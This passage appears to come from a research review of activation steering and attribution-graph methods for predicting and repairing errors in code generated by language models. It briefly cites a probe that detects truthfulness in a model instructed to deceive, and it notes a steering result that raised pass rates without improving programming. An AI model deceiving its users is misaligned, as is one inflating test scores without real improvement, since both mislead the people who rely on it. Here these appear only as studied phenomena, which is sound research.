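*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used such features to compare what a probe detects with what affects a model's answers. The probe detects truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B, which answered "True" or "False" to factual statements after being told to deceive. Removing 23 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer changed 10.5% of the answers. Removing 23 that mattered mainly to the probe changed 5.9%, and removing 23 random ones changed 1.0%.

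Changing the features influenced the answers without making them more accurate. In a test on 800 statements with 16 shared features, 86 answers switched from "True" to "False" and 4 switched the other way.

### CodeCircuit: predicting errors from attribution graphs

CodeCircuit, He and colleagues' line-level predictor, gets its inputs from attribution graphs. To build each graph, the researchers replace some of the model's internal calculations with features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. The nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible next tokens and the part of the calculation that the features do not capture. Each connection shows how much one node contributes to another, with the attention patterns held fixed. The researchers remove weak nodes and connections before summarising the graph for the classifier.

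Gemma-2-2B wrote the code for MBPP tasks and for versions of them in Java and C++. The AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.80 given earlier, for training and testing on the same language, come from these lines:

| Language | Lines | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 1,447 | 81.6% |
| Java | 3,126 | 61.7% |
| C++ | 3,423 | 66.8% |

The way GPT-4o labelled the lines may have made the labels easier to predict. It had to mark every line after the first violation of the task as wrong too, so lines near the end of a program are more likely to be marked as wrong. Later lines also come after more text, which probably activates more features, and the number of active features is one of the classifier's inputs. The AUROC rose from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 for longer programs, where position should be more informative. He et al. do not compare their method with a classifier that uses only the line number.

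The connections in a graph estimate influence inside the model, but the classifier only learns which graphs tend to accompany wrong lines, so predicting errors this way doesn't involve intervening on the model. He and colleagues also intervened on a binary search program. The model had written `high = mid`, which can make the search loop forever. When they suppressed one feature, the model wrote `high = mid - 1` instead, and the program worked.

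They mention other successful corrections but don't report a success rate or a comparison with random features. Each graph can contain up to 8,192 features, so a search through them may well find one that fixes a particular line by chance.

### Why breaking code is weaker evidence than repairing it

A program works only if every essential part is right, so many different changes can break it, but a repair has to make the right change in the right place. The faulty program for HumanEval/121 needs a different number in one comparison, while another program may need a missing line added or a new algorithm. Miglani and colleagues point out that these failures share a label but need different edits, and that a single direction cannot specify all of those edits.

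Failures caused by subtracting a direction are therefore weaker evidence than repairs caused by adding it. They are informative only if random directions of the same size do less damage, as they did for DiffuCoder. Even then, the direction may affect something more basic than the algorithm. In the 30-task experiment, pushing towards failing programs reduced the number of generated programs that compiled from 26 to 16 and the number that passed from 15 to 5, so broken syntax could explain much of the drop in passes.

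Repair may be easier when the errors are alike. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2025) used steering to correct models that predicted the wrong type for a value, such as a number instead of text. The model only has to replace one type with another, which is a much narrower task than fixing a whole program.

Steering can also change test results by changing how readily the model edits code. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, repeatedly asked Qwen2.5-7B to fix bugs in C++ programs, some of which were already correct. They computed a direction from the model's own verdicts rather than from test results. Subtracting this direction stopped the model from editing at all, so it broke no correct programs and fixed no faulty ones. Because the unsteered model often broke correct programs, this raised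 the final pass rate without making the model better at programming.

Gains may also come from changes in format. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026), simple mean-difference directions changed which programming language or library a model used, sometimes against the prompt's instructions. A correctness direction could likewise make a model use the expected output format or finish its code within the length limit. Tahimic and Cheng's steering feature made spaces, tabs and comments more likely, although some of the repairs changed the program's logic. Akyash and colleagues report that their method also produced more designs with valid syntax.

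Researchers could separate these effects by counting repairs only among programs that had run to the end and returned a wrong answer. This would exclude repairs of formatting errors that prevent a program from running. Changing the hidden states along random directions would show how many of the remaining repairs to expect by chance.
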